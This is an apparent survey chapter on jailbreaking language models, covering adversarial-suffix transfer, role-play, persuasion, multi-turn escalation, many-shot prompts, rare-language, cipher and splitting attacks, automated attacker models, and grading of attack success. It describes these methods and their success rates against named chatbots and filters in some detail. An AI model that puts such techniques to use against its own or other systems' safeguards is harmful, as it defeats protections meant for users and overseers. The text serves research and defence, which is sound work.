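Results from Meade and colleagues suggest that imitating a chatbot is not enough to produce suffixes that transfer to it. They imitated Llama-2-7B-Chat by training its base model, the version without refusal training, on the chatbot's answers. The imitation refused almost every harmful request in ordinary tests, yet GCG could jailbreak it within a few steps. Hardly any of the suffixes they tried from 21 models and combinations of models, including the imitation, transferred to the real Llama-2-7B-Chat.

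In the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023), who co-wrote the GCG paper, also considers the copying explanation incomplete, because the suffixes worked on models unrelated to Vicuna. He thinks the most likely cause is that developers train their models on much the same internet text. Image classifiers pick up patterns that mean nothing to people but do help predict the right label. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures may learn the same patterns, and an attack that exploits them will then work on both. Language models might share patterns in the same way. Kolter presents this as a hypothesis and adds that "we actually don't know".

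The suffixes also contain some readable English. One included something like an instruction to repeat the first sentence and begin with "Sure", which is close to GCG's target output. Any model that understands English might follow such an instruction. Zou and colleagues noticed more readable text when they searched over several requests and models at once. But simply telling GPT-3.5 to begin with "Sure, here's" worked on only 5.7% of requests, so readable instructions like this probably explain only a small part of the transfer.

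*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) compared the numerical representations of adversarial strings that look like nonsense with those of ordinary sentences. The strings lay close to the harmful text the search had tried to elicit, and to unrelated sentences with a similar meaning. The paper suggests that a model may process such a string as if it were meaningful harmful text. If different models represent meaning in similar ways, the same string could work on several of them, though the paper leaves transfer as an open problem.

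Transfer also depends on when the search stops. In the run on Vicuna and Guanaco, the loss fell steeply during the first half and then levelled off, while the success rate on commercial models rose during the first half and fell during the second. Later steps seem to fit the suffix to quirks of the source models that other models don't share. A longer search therefore usually produces a suffix that works better on the source models, but that suffix can transfer worse. In some cases, an earlier suffix would have transferred better than the lowest-loss one that Zou and colleagues used.

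### What a suffix changes inside a model

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati et al., 2025) looked for a property that would predict which suffixes transfer. It built on earlier work that had found a "refusal direction" in models' activations, which is the average activation at the last token of harmful requests minus the same average for harmless requests. Adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones.

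A suffix that works should move the activations away from refusal. Ball and colleagues measure this movement, which they call the suffix push, as

push = ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨a′, v⟩

Here v is the refusal direction, a is the list of activations for the request alone, and a′ is the list for the request with the suffix. The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the products. Suppose the lists had only two entries, with v = (1, 0), a = (4, 1) and a′ = (1, 3). The push would be 4 − 1 = 3. The change in the second entry, from 1 to 3, is a sideways shift that doesn't affect the push, because the second entry of v is 0.

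One study used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four small open models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 results per model. On all four models, suffixes that pushed the model's internal activations further away from refusal succeeded more often. An increase of one standard deviation in this push was associated with odds of success about 3.6 times higher on Llama-3.2-1B and about 35 times higher on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes transferred only slightly better between requests with similar meanings, which suggests that a suffix acts on refusal in general more than on a particular topic.

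There is much less evidence about transfer between models. Ball and colleagues tested one pair, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Suffixes from Llama, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama. The push again predicted success on Qwen, but too few Qwen suffixes worked on Llama for a useful analysis. If the same asymmetry holds for other models, an attacker who computes suffixes on a weakly protected open model will have trouble jailbreaking a well-protected commercial one.

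To test whether the push helps cause success, they changed GCG's loss to reward a larger push. On Llama-3.2-1B, the success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best setting. When they rewarded a larger sideways shift instead, it rose from 1.45% to 2.65%, which is only 24 more successes in 2,000 attempts. Both rates rose as expected, but the attacks were still very weak.

Ben-Tov and colleagues had found that successful suffixes dominate the marker tokens just before the answer. To test this further, they paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests. They then took what the model had computed from earlier text at those markers in each successful attack and copied it into the failed one, which made most of the failed attacks succeed. Reducing the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's message to the markers to a tenth of their strength lowered GCG's success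 rate from 60% to 9% on Gemma2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. The models lost at most about two percentage points on two tests of general ability.

The researchers used the same finding to improve the attack, changing GCG's loss to reward suffixes for drawing the markers' attention, without adding computing time. Suffixes made from a single request then worked on an average of 21% of harmful requests to Gemma2-2B, up from 11%, and on 9% for Llama-3.1-8B, up from 2%. All of these tests used each suffix on the model it came from. The results help to explain why one suffix works on many requests, but they don't show that the same mechanism makes a suffix work on other models.

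Qi and colleagues, who had traced refusal mainly to the first few tokens of an answer, tested whether training could extend it deeper into the answer. They wrote 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and then break off into a refusal, and used them to retrain Llama-2-7B-Chat. GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. This supports the view that GCG exploits shallow refusal training. Such training may also help explain transfer. If many developers train their models on similar refusals, those models will share the weakness, and a suffix that gets one model past the first few tokens may do the same to another.

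Researchers are still working on refusals that still work later in a harmful answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a new way of ordering the training examples with standard preference training. The new method suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer, on average over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the markers that open an assistant's answer and inserted them again partway through a harmful answer. The model's activations at the inserted markers gave a much clearer sign that the text was harmful than its activations at ordinary tokens, so the markers that GCG suffixes take over are also useful for detecting harm after an answer has begun.

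### Disclosure and the companies' responses

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that they disclosed their methods the same week the paper came out, which left the companies a few days at most.

The companies replied publicly in general terms, and none announced a fix for the underlying weakness. Anthropic said it was researching ways to block such attacks and that there was "more work to be done". OpenAI thanked the researchers for the disclosure and said it was consistently working to make its models more robust. Google said it would keep improving the safeguards in Bard, its chatbot at the time.

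A company can easily block a known suffix by looking for the exact string. Zou and colleagues therefore expected their published strings to stop working, but they doubted that anyone could fully remove the weakness that made new ones possible. Metz reports that they withheld some suffixes to limit misuse. They defended publishing the method by arguing that it was simple and that any determined team could have discovered it. They also thought publication would add little harm for the time being, because handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely.

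In December 2023, more than four months after Zou et al. (2023) appeared, Kolter used a suffix on GPT-3.5 in front of an audience. The chatbot refused to explain how to start a car without a key, but gave instructions when he added the suffix. He said this worked about half the time and that GPT-4 was harder to attack. Anthropic had made Claude-1 much more resistant since the paper, but his group could still get past its safeguards with some manual work.

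The research also fed a dispute about open models. *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, published by the Center for AI Safety, where two of the GCG paper's co-authors worked, called the attack a risk created by Meta's decision to let anyone download Llama 2. But the suffixes tested on commercial chatbots came from Vicuna and Guanaco, so withholding Llama 2 would not have prevented that experiment. Still, if models share weaknesses, a company can't fully protect its own model by keeping it secret while similar models are open. Meta told The New York Times that openness would speed up progress and help people understand the risks.

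### Transfer in 2025 and 2026

The models in the 2023 experiment are long out of date, and it is unclear how well the method works on their successors. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) treats transfer as a major vulnerability of leading systems, arguing that attackers can compute universal jailbreaks on open models such as GPT-OSS, Llama and Gemma, then use the same text on larger commercial ones. However, it relies on earlier work, including the 2023 paper, to show that leading models are susceptible, and does not measure suffix transfer to them itself.

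Matt Fredrikson, another author of the GCG paper, discussed the subject on a podcast in September 2026. The summary of the episode, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, mentions jailbreaks found on small open models "that transferred straight to frontier systems", but doesn't specify which jailbreaks, which systems or when. Fredrikson may have been describing the 2023 experiment, so the summary is weak evidence that the attack works on today's systems.

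*Snare* (2026), a paper on defending models against suffix searches, tested suffixes from three open models on a range of other open and closed models. Those from Llama-3-8B transferred best to models with a different architecture. Suffixes that often worked on an original model never worked on versions of the same model adapted with LoRA, a low-compute form of further training that adds a small set of new weights. Ordinary retraining may not have such a large effect, but the result shows that a suffix can stop working after a fairly small change to a model.

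There are other reasons to expect lower success rates than in 2023. The easiest target then was the model that Vicuna had been trained to imitate, and in the later tests on open models, preference optimisation often stopped transfer. At least one newer open model, GPT-OSS-20B, also resisted direct attack well, though the searches were short. Even if a suffix overcomes a commercial model's refusal training, the answer may now have to pass classifiers that developers have trained specifically to resist jailbreaks.

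None of this rules out transfer to a current system. An attacker can use larger open models, search for longer, stop the search at a better moment and try hundreds of suffixes instead of four. A convincing test would use all of these methods against a named commercial model, with a reliable judge assessing the answers. It would also report each suffix's success rate separately, because an ensemble's success rate rises with the number of attempts even if no single suffix transfers well.

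## Jailbreaks written in ordinary language, code or pieces

Many jailbreaks are plain requests that somebody has reworded, disguised or broken up, so anyone who can type a message can try them without computing a suffix. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) trace the success of these jailbreaks to two weaknesses in refusal training.

They call the first weakness competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to produce plausible text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can make these aims conflict by writing a prompt that the chatbot can refuse only by producing implausible text or failing to follow instructions.

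The second weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from far fewer and less varied examples, so it may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this distinction to examine whether techniques that a model resists one at a time succeed in combination.

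Both weaknesses are in the model itself. Whether a content filter also fails depends on which text it checks and whether it can interpret that text.

### Testing the two explanations

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main test used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, which the companies had used to guide their refusal training. They labelled the answers by hand and counted any answer on the forbidden topic as a success, whatever its quality. Some of the attack success rates were:

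| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Instruction to open with agreement | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Request and answer in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Sensitive words split into fragments | 34% | 59% |
| Best combination for each model | 94% | 84% |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

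Wei and colleagues ran controls on two of these attacks to test the role of competing objectives. When they told GPT-4 to open with "Hello!" instead of agreement, the success rate fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the rules that banned refusal wording, the rate fell from 25% to zero. The exact instructions therefore mattered, though with 32 requests the first difference amounts to about five answers.

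The evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from requests written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of these requests, but it rarely refused. In 91% of cases its answer was unclear, usually because it could not read the request. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it could read Base64.

Claude resisted the role-play prompts, but it also refused a harmless question put to it through them. This resistance didn't protect it from other methods. On 317 new requests, at least one of the three best attacks worked 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. These models are now far out of date, but the experiment shows why training a model against one kind of jailbreak may leave it open to others.

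### Role-play and claims of permission

"Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts tell the model to play a character with no restrictions. They give dense instructions for the part, so refusing would mean failing to follow them. Other prompts claim that the model has permission to ignore its rules, for example because it is in a special developer mode. In tests by Wei and colleagues, one prompt of this kind worked for 53% of requests to GPT-4 and for none to Claude.

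In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from users' own labels. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts, and often combined several kinds of deception. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days.

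They then tested six models with questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's rules restricted. The five most effective prompts reached a 95% success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them had been online for over 240 days. Some of the topics were fairly mild, however. Across all six models, success rates were highest for political lobbying (85.5%) and legal opinions (79.4%).

Shen and colleagues also added three external filters. OpenAI's moderation filter lowered the success rate the most, but by only 9.1 percentage points. The other two lowered it by 3.0 and 1.9. Role-play leaves an answer readable, so part of the explanation may be that the filters were designed to detect content such as hate or violence, which a legal opinion doesn't normally contain.

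OpenAI seems to have added a safeguard against the shared prompts, though it did not describe one. On the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts had a success rate below 10%. But when Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate of those prompts rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. The safeguard apparently relied heavily on recognizing familiar wording.

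### Persuasion

Persuasion exploits competing objectives without asking the model to play a role. Developers reward models for being polite and cooperative, and models learn from human text in which people defer to experts and do favours for friends. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested whether this makes models susceptible to the persuasion techniques that work on people.

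"Call Me A Jerk" (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. Matching requests, written with and without each principle, asked GPT-4o mini to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Over 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised the rate of compliance from 33% to 72%. GPT-4o mini is a small model, though, and insulting users who ask for it poses little danger.

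Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering, and asked only about making six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and version of the request, for a total of 126,000 (3 × 6 × 7 × 2 × 500). A language model rated the answers, and its ratings agreed well with those of two people.

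Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. All seven principles had an effect. Claims of authority raised compliance from 25% to 35%, and appeals to a shared identity raised it from 23% to 45%. The largest rise, from 47% to 83%, came from commitment, in which the user first gets the model to agree to an easier, related request. The models' reasoning sometimes mentioned the user's flattery, but reasoning did not make the models immune to these techniques.

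Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, where persuasion has the most room to change the result. Its average effect might be much smaller for requests that the models almost always refuse. Compliance also ranged from 19% to 57% across the neutral versions of the request, which were meant to contain no persuasion. That 38-point gap is more than twice the average effect of persuasion, so the way a user frames a request can matter more than the psychological principle in it.

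These studies tested whether the models would comply. A friendly tone gives an input filter little extra to detect, because the forbidden subject is still stated openly and the filter presumably checks for that anyway. The answer is also in plain language, so an output filter can read it.

### Gradual escalation

Multi-turn attacks extend the commitment effect over a whole conversation. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) of Microsoft introduced one called Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The user starts with a general question about the subject, then keeps asking the model to develop its own previous answer, moving closer to the forbidden content each time. The user's messages look harmless because the model supplies the forbidden material. Each answer also makes a refusal a less plausible continuation of the conversation.

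Researchers tested Crescendo by hand on seven models with ten tasks, ranging from drug recipes to a rant full of swearing. They allowed up to four attempts per task and usually reworded any message that the model had refused. The models complied in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task. In two of those cases, both on Google's Gemini, an output filter blocked the answer, but the attack worked when the researchers used the model without the filter. Crescendo defeats refusal training and any input filter that reads one message at a time, but an output filter can still recognise the harmful answer.

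A longer conversation also gives the attacker more attempts, which might account for the success. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested this by comparing escalation with plain persistence, in which the attacker keeps rewording the refused request for a similar number of turns:

| Approach | Llama-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct request | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
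| Persistence | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Escalation | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Persistence added at most six percentage points, so the number of turns explains little of the attack's success. A second experiment kept the number of turns fixed and varied the preliminary questions. On Llama-3, attacks with increasingly harmful questions succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 48% for questions in random order and 46% for mild questions throughout. On Vicuna-7B, mild questions did as well as increasingly harmful ones, so attacks on a weakly protected model may not need escalation.

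A skilled attacker may not need many turns either. *PsychJail* (2026) trained a model to persuade four other models in up to five turns, and most of its successes came in the first. Because the training rewarded early success, this result shows that a quick attack can work but doesn't rule out that more turns would help.

Defences that work on single messages can fail over a conversation. Circuit breakers, for example, train a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful content. Earlier research found that they cut the success rate of various single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), an automated version of Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time against a model with this defence. A language model scored those attacks and sometimes misjudged whether they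 had succeeded, but its errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Success rates from different multi-turn studies are hard to compare because the studies use different requests, turn limits, judges and stopping rules (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). *MT-JailBench* (2026) therefore tested attacks under the same conditions. An attack that combined the best parts of existing attacks outperformed them on 19 of 21 models. Changing the judge still changed the measured success rates substantially.

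*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that the remedy is for filters to read more of the conversation. This takes more computing time, and a filter must also tell an attack from an innocent conversation that gradually becomes more specific, as most do.

### Long contexts full of examples

An attacker can also invent a conversation instead of leading the model through a real one. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes prompts that contain a long series of made-up exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. The model still refuses when the prompt contains only a few examples, but it follows the pattern when there are enough of them, and Anthropic tested up to 256. Such prompts became practical only when developers increased the amount of text a model could read at once, from about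 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to as many as a million a year later.

The attack uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that the attack's effectiveness follows a power law across a range of realistic settings. This means that each doubling of the number of examples changes the result by about the same factor. If going from 16 to 32 examples cut some measure of the model's resistance by a fifth, going from 128 to 256 would also cut it by about a fifth. Anthropic found the same kind of curve when models learned harmless tasks from examples.

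This is a case of competing objectives, because continuing the pattern conflicts with refusing. It may also involve mismatched generalisation if refusal training contained few inputs of that length. Larger models often needed fewer examples, probably because they learn better from them.

Anthropic trained a model to refuse such prompts, but this only increased the number of examples an attacker needed. Checking and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the success rate from 61% to 2%. The prompt contains hundreds of undisguised harmful exchanges, which an input filter can find if it reads the whole prompt. Many other jailbreaks evade this kind of filter.

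### Rare languages

A jailbreak that exploits mismatched generalisation only needs a form of text that the model understands but its refusal training didn't cover. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put the 520 harmful behaviours in AdvBench into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4, translated the answers back and labelled them by hand.

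GPT-4 complied with under 1% of the requests in English, but with 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic, two languages with little training text. An attacker who tried each request in these two languages and in Hmong and Guarani would have succeeded in at least one language on 79% of requests. The figure was 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of text, including Thai and Ukrainian, and 11% for four with a lot, including Italian and Arabic.

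Using a rare language can also make the attack fail. In Hmong and Guarani, about two-thirds of the answers were unclear, often because GPT-4 identified or translated the text instead of acting on it. Even successful answers were less detailed than those from an English role-play prompt. The attack works best when the model handles a language fairly well but its training included few refusals in that language.

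Yong and colleagues measured whether GPT-4 itself refused, although they describe the attack as getting past its "safety filter". A separate filter fails only if it handles the language worse than the model does. An operator can reverse the attacker's translation by translating text into English before checking it.

The same study shows how quickly a known weakness can disappear. Base64 succeeded on 0.19% of its requests, compared with 34% of Wei and colleagues' requests to an earlier GPT-4. The two sets of requests were different, but OpenAI had probably trained the model to resist Base64 in the meantime. The results for rare languages are just as old and are weak evidence about current models.

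### Ciphers and code

A cipher can replace letters, words or whole phrases according to a rule that the attacker explains in the prompt. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes related attacks. One encrypts the request, supplies a decryption program and presents both as code to complete. Another replaces a sensitive word with a picture of the word made from typed characters. In each case the model has to work out the request before it can answer, and by then it may be treating the request as a puzzle or a programming task.

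Encoding a request can defeat every layer at once. A cipher can hide the request from an input filter that cannot decode it, and can put it in a form that the model never learned to refuse. If the attacker also asks for an encoded answer, the output filter may be unable to read that too. Wei and colleagues therefore argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Otherwise, attackers may be able to exploit any skill that the model has and the filter lacks.

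Recent results support part of this argument. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, 19 of which used ciphers. The more capable models could decode ciphers that the least capable one could not. But when the researchers ran Anthropic's current classifier on the exchanges from 25 harmful biology requests, most of the jailbreaks almost never got past it. Complex ciphers evaded it in 52% to 92% of cases, but they also reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. A classifier trained on disguised text can evidently catch most ciphers.

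Attackers can also exploit a model's ability to run programs. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, August 2026) describes a technique that keeps instructions encrypted until software inside the system's own protected environment decrypts them. Even a capable input filter would receive only the encrypted text if it checked only the original message. It would have to check the text again after decryption.

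### Requests split into pieces

An attacker can split a request into pieces while leaving the words readable. In the simplest version, described by Chen and colleagues, the attacker gives the model fragments that look harmless individually and asks it to put them together. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out the sensitive phrases to split, and the resulting prompts worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 59% of requests to Claude. Splitting can get past both an input filter that looks for suspicious phrases and the model's own refusals. It does not hide the answer, which comes out whole unless the attacker disguises it too.

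Attacks that split the task across separate conversations are harder to stop. Li and colleagues describe attacks that divide a harmful program into ordinary functions, request each one in a new session and assemble them afterwards. Each request and each answer may be acceptable on its own, so the attacker can obtain all the parts even when refusal training, input filters and output filters work as intended. Only monitoring that connects the sessions could reveal the purpose, and an attacker can make that difficult by using several accounts or several companies' models.

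Splitting a task into pieces doesn't fit either of Wei and colleagues' categories, because the model hasn't failed to recognise anything it was shown. It also has the least experimental support of the attacks described here. Li and colleagues found no published version suitable for a controlled test, so they analysed it without measuring how often it works. The attacker has to know how to divide the task and combine the results, which may require much of the expertise that a novice lacks. Some researchers have nevertheless used splitting and encoding to argue that no output filter can be complete.

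### Models that write the jailbreaks

Rewording a request by hand takes time and some skill, but a model can do the work. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. It is called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) and repeats four steps:

1. An attacker model, which knows the forbidden goal, writes a prompt.
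2. The target model answers it.
3. A judge, usually another model, decides whether the answer achieves the goal.
4. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and writes an improved prompt.

The attacker model's instructions suggest logical arguments, appeals to authority and role-play, so PAIR mostly automates attacks on competing objectives. It needs only black-box access. Chao and colleagues ran 30 loops of up to three rounds for each request, or at most 90 queries, whereas GCG evaluates about 256,000 candidates.

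On 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It did far worse against Llama-2 (4%), Claude-1 (3%) and Claude-2 (0%). The judge, Llama Guard, had missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human experts identified in a separate test, which would make these rates too low. It had also wrongly flagged 7% of the other answers, and because PAIR could make up to 90 attempts per request, such errors could make the rates too high.

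Readable prompts also transferred better to GPT-4 than suffixes did. Of the prompts PAIR found on Vicuna, 27% worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's suffixes. On GPT-3.5 the rates were similar, at 52% for PAIR and 57% for GCG, which fits the idea that suffixes found on Vicuna benefit from the resemblance between Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

In PAIR, the target sees each new prompt without the earlier ones. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) let the attacker hold a conversation of up to ten turns with the target. They gave four reasoning models a harmful goal and general advice on persuasion, and the models planned their own attacks on nine target models. The attackers used flattery or built rapport in about 85% of their messages and claimed an educational or research purpose in about 69%.

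Their headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 harmful requests got the worst possible score in at least one of 36 pairings of attacker and target. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later additions, repeats the figure as an overall rate. The results for single targets are more informative. Across all four attackers, 90% of the requests succeeded at least once against DeepSeek-V3, 61% against GPT-4o and 3% against Claude 4 Sonnet. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests against at least one target, but Qwen3 did so on only 13%, partly because it kept revealing its plans to the target.

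Hagendorff and colleagues attribute the success to reasoning. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, as the attacker on ten of the requests, only four of 900 answers got the worst score. This result is suggestive, but they tested only one non-reasoning model. In another small test, they added an instruction to every message telling the target to refuse if the conversation had been moving towards harm, and only five of 900 messages led to a jailbreak. They did not measure how many harmless conversations the instruction would spoil.

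An automated attack can target a content filter as well as the model's refusals. It can treat a blocked message like any other failure and keep rewriting it until a version passes. Xin and colleagues used this kind of rewriting to attack Mistral-7B, and the attack sometimes evaded OpenAI's moderation filter too.

### An honest request for security help

A programmer who has repaired a flaw in her company's web server might ask a chatbot to write an attack on the flaw to check the repair. Her request is legitimate, but AdvBench lists a very similar one, for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, among its harmful behaviours. The worry behind such rules is serious. According to Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models in 2026 over concerns that users could coax them into revealing security flaws.

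If a filter blocks the programmer, she may explain that she is responsible for the server, describe the task as testing, or ask for one part at a time. An attacker would do the same, claiming permission or splitting up the request. The only difference is that she is telling the truth, but neither the model nor the filter can check this from the text.

Whether she has jailbroken the system depends on what its safeguards are meant to prevent. If the developer wants to block all attack code, including harmless uses, she has jailbroken it, although nobody is worse off. If the developer wants to stop only malicious hacking, the block was a false positive and she has worked around it. The categories describe how a prompt gets past a safeguard, but not whether the safeguard should have blocked it.

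The form of a jailbreak helps to predict how a stricter safeguard would affect honest users. Few of them invent ciphers, so a filter can flag ciphers without affecting many people, though programmers do send Base64 for ordinary reasons. Blocking rare languages would be much worse, since Yong and colleagues estimate that about 1.2 billion people speak them. Ignoring every claim of permission would shut out programmers who have permission along with attackers who lie about it. To tell them apart, a company needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity or the account's history.

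## Measuring whether an attack beats the filter as well as the model

An attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests that an attack gets a model to comply with. Two teams can run the same attack on the same model and get very different rates if one counts vaguer answers as successes or allows more tries. Many published rates come from models tested without any filter, so a high rate doesn't show that the attack would work on a deployed chatbot.

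### Refusal phrases and empty answers

Many early studies counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. This rule takes little effort to apply, but it also counts gibberish, changes of subject and vague remarks as successes.

To measure how much the rule matters, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests for each model. By the phrase rule, translating requests into rare languages was the best attack, with 144 successes in 150 cases (96%). When a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were, translation was the worst attack, with four successes (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English.

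The stricter standard comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0 because it sets "refused" to 1. An answer that complies but contains nothing specific or convincing also scores 0. A compliant answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625.

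To test this and other graders, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers obtained with 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase rule scored answers 0.48 higher than the human raters on average, and StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 higher. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase rule's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so a researcher who used it to find the strongest attack would have tended to pick a weak one. The correlation was 0.85 for StrongREJECT and 0.82 for HarmBench, a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers, so a grader doesn't need StrongREJECT's formula to rank jailbreaks well.

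OpenAI's moderation filter was a poor grader for the opposite reason. On answers that people had rated at least somewhat harmful, its average error was 0.76, which suggests it flagged few of them.

With the stricter grading, most of the 37 jailbreaks tested scored well below the rates reported in the papers that introduced them. GCG suffixes still worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-70B, perhaps because developers had trained the newer models against them. Yet when Souly and colleagues took the best of the 37 results for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 on all three models, so an attacker who could try every jailbreak would nearly always have succeeded.

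The phrase rule can also miss successes. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the stricter standard counted persuasion as successful on all 50 requests to Vicuna, but the phrase rule counted only 46, probably because some helpful answers also contained an apology or a warning. Their grader used the StrongREJECT instructions with a different language model and had not been checked against human ratings, so its exact figures are less certain than the very large gap it found for translation.

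### Repeated tries

If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try independently has a probability p = 0.01 of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one try and 63% with 100. The same attack can therefore have a success rate of 1% in a paper that allows one try and 63% in a paper that allows 100.

The formula assumes every request is equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose half the requests have a 2% chance per try and the model always refuses the rest. The average chance per try is still 1%, but only 43% of requests succeed within 100 tries, and the success rate can never exceed 50%. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because p rises from one try to the next.

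Grading errors accumulate in the same way. If a grader mistakes 1% of refusals for successes, it will report success on 63% of requests after 100 tries at each, even if the model refused every time.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each, without a jailbreak. The model ran at a common default setting that makes word choice partly random. None of the requests succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries, all 50 had succeeded under the phrase rule and half under the stricter grader. One of the researchers read the answers and informally put the figure at about 42%, which supports the stricter grader. A refusal on the first try is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

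The number of tries each attack gets can reverse a comparison between them. On Vicuna, an attack that automatically rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 32% for one that hides the request in layers of fiction, but the rewriting attack could obtain up to 25 answers per request and the fiction attack only one. When both could obtain up to five, the fiction attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. The rewriting attack also ran one search in the second test instead of five separate ones, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

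### Ten attacks against six filters

In December 2025, Xin and colleagues published a test of how well existing jailbreaks work when filters check both the request and the answer. They combined several benchmarks, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 harmful requests. They ran ten attacks on five open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, but did not run every attack on every model. They did not test GCG, but one of the ten attacks also searches for a suffix, by trying random changes.

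Of the six filters, OpenAI's moderation filter and Llama Guard classify harmful content, while PromptGuard and InjecGuard look for signs of an attack. GradSafe examines the gradients that a prompt produces inside a language model. The sixth, o3, is a general reasoning model that was asked whether the text was harmful.

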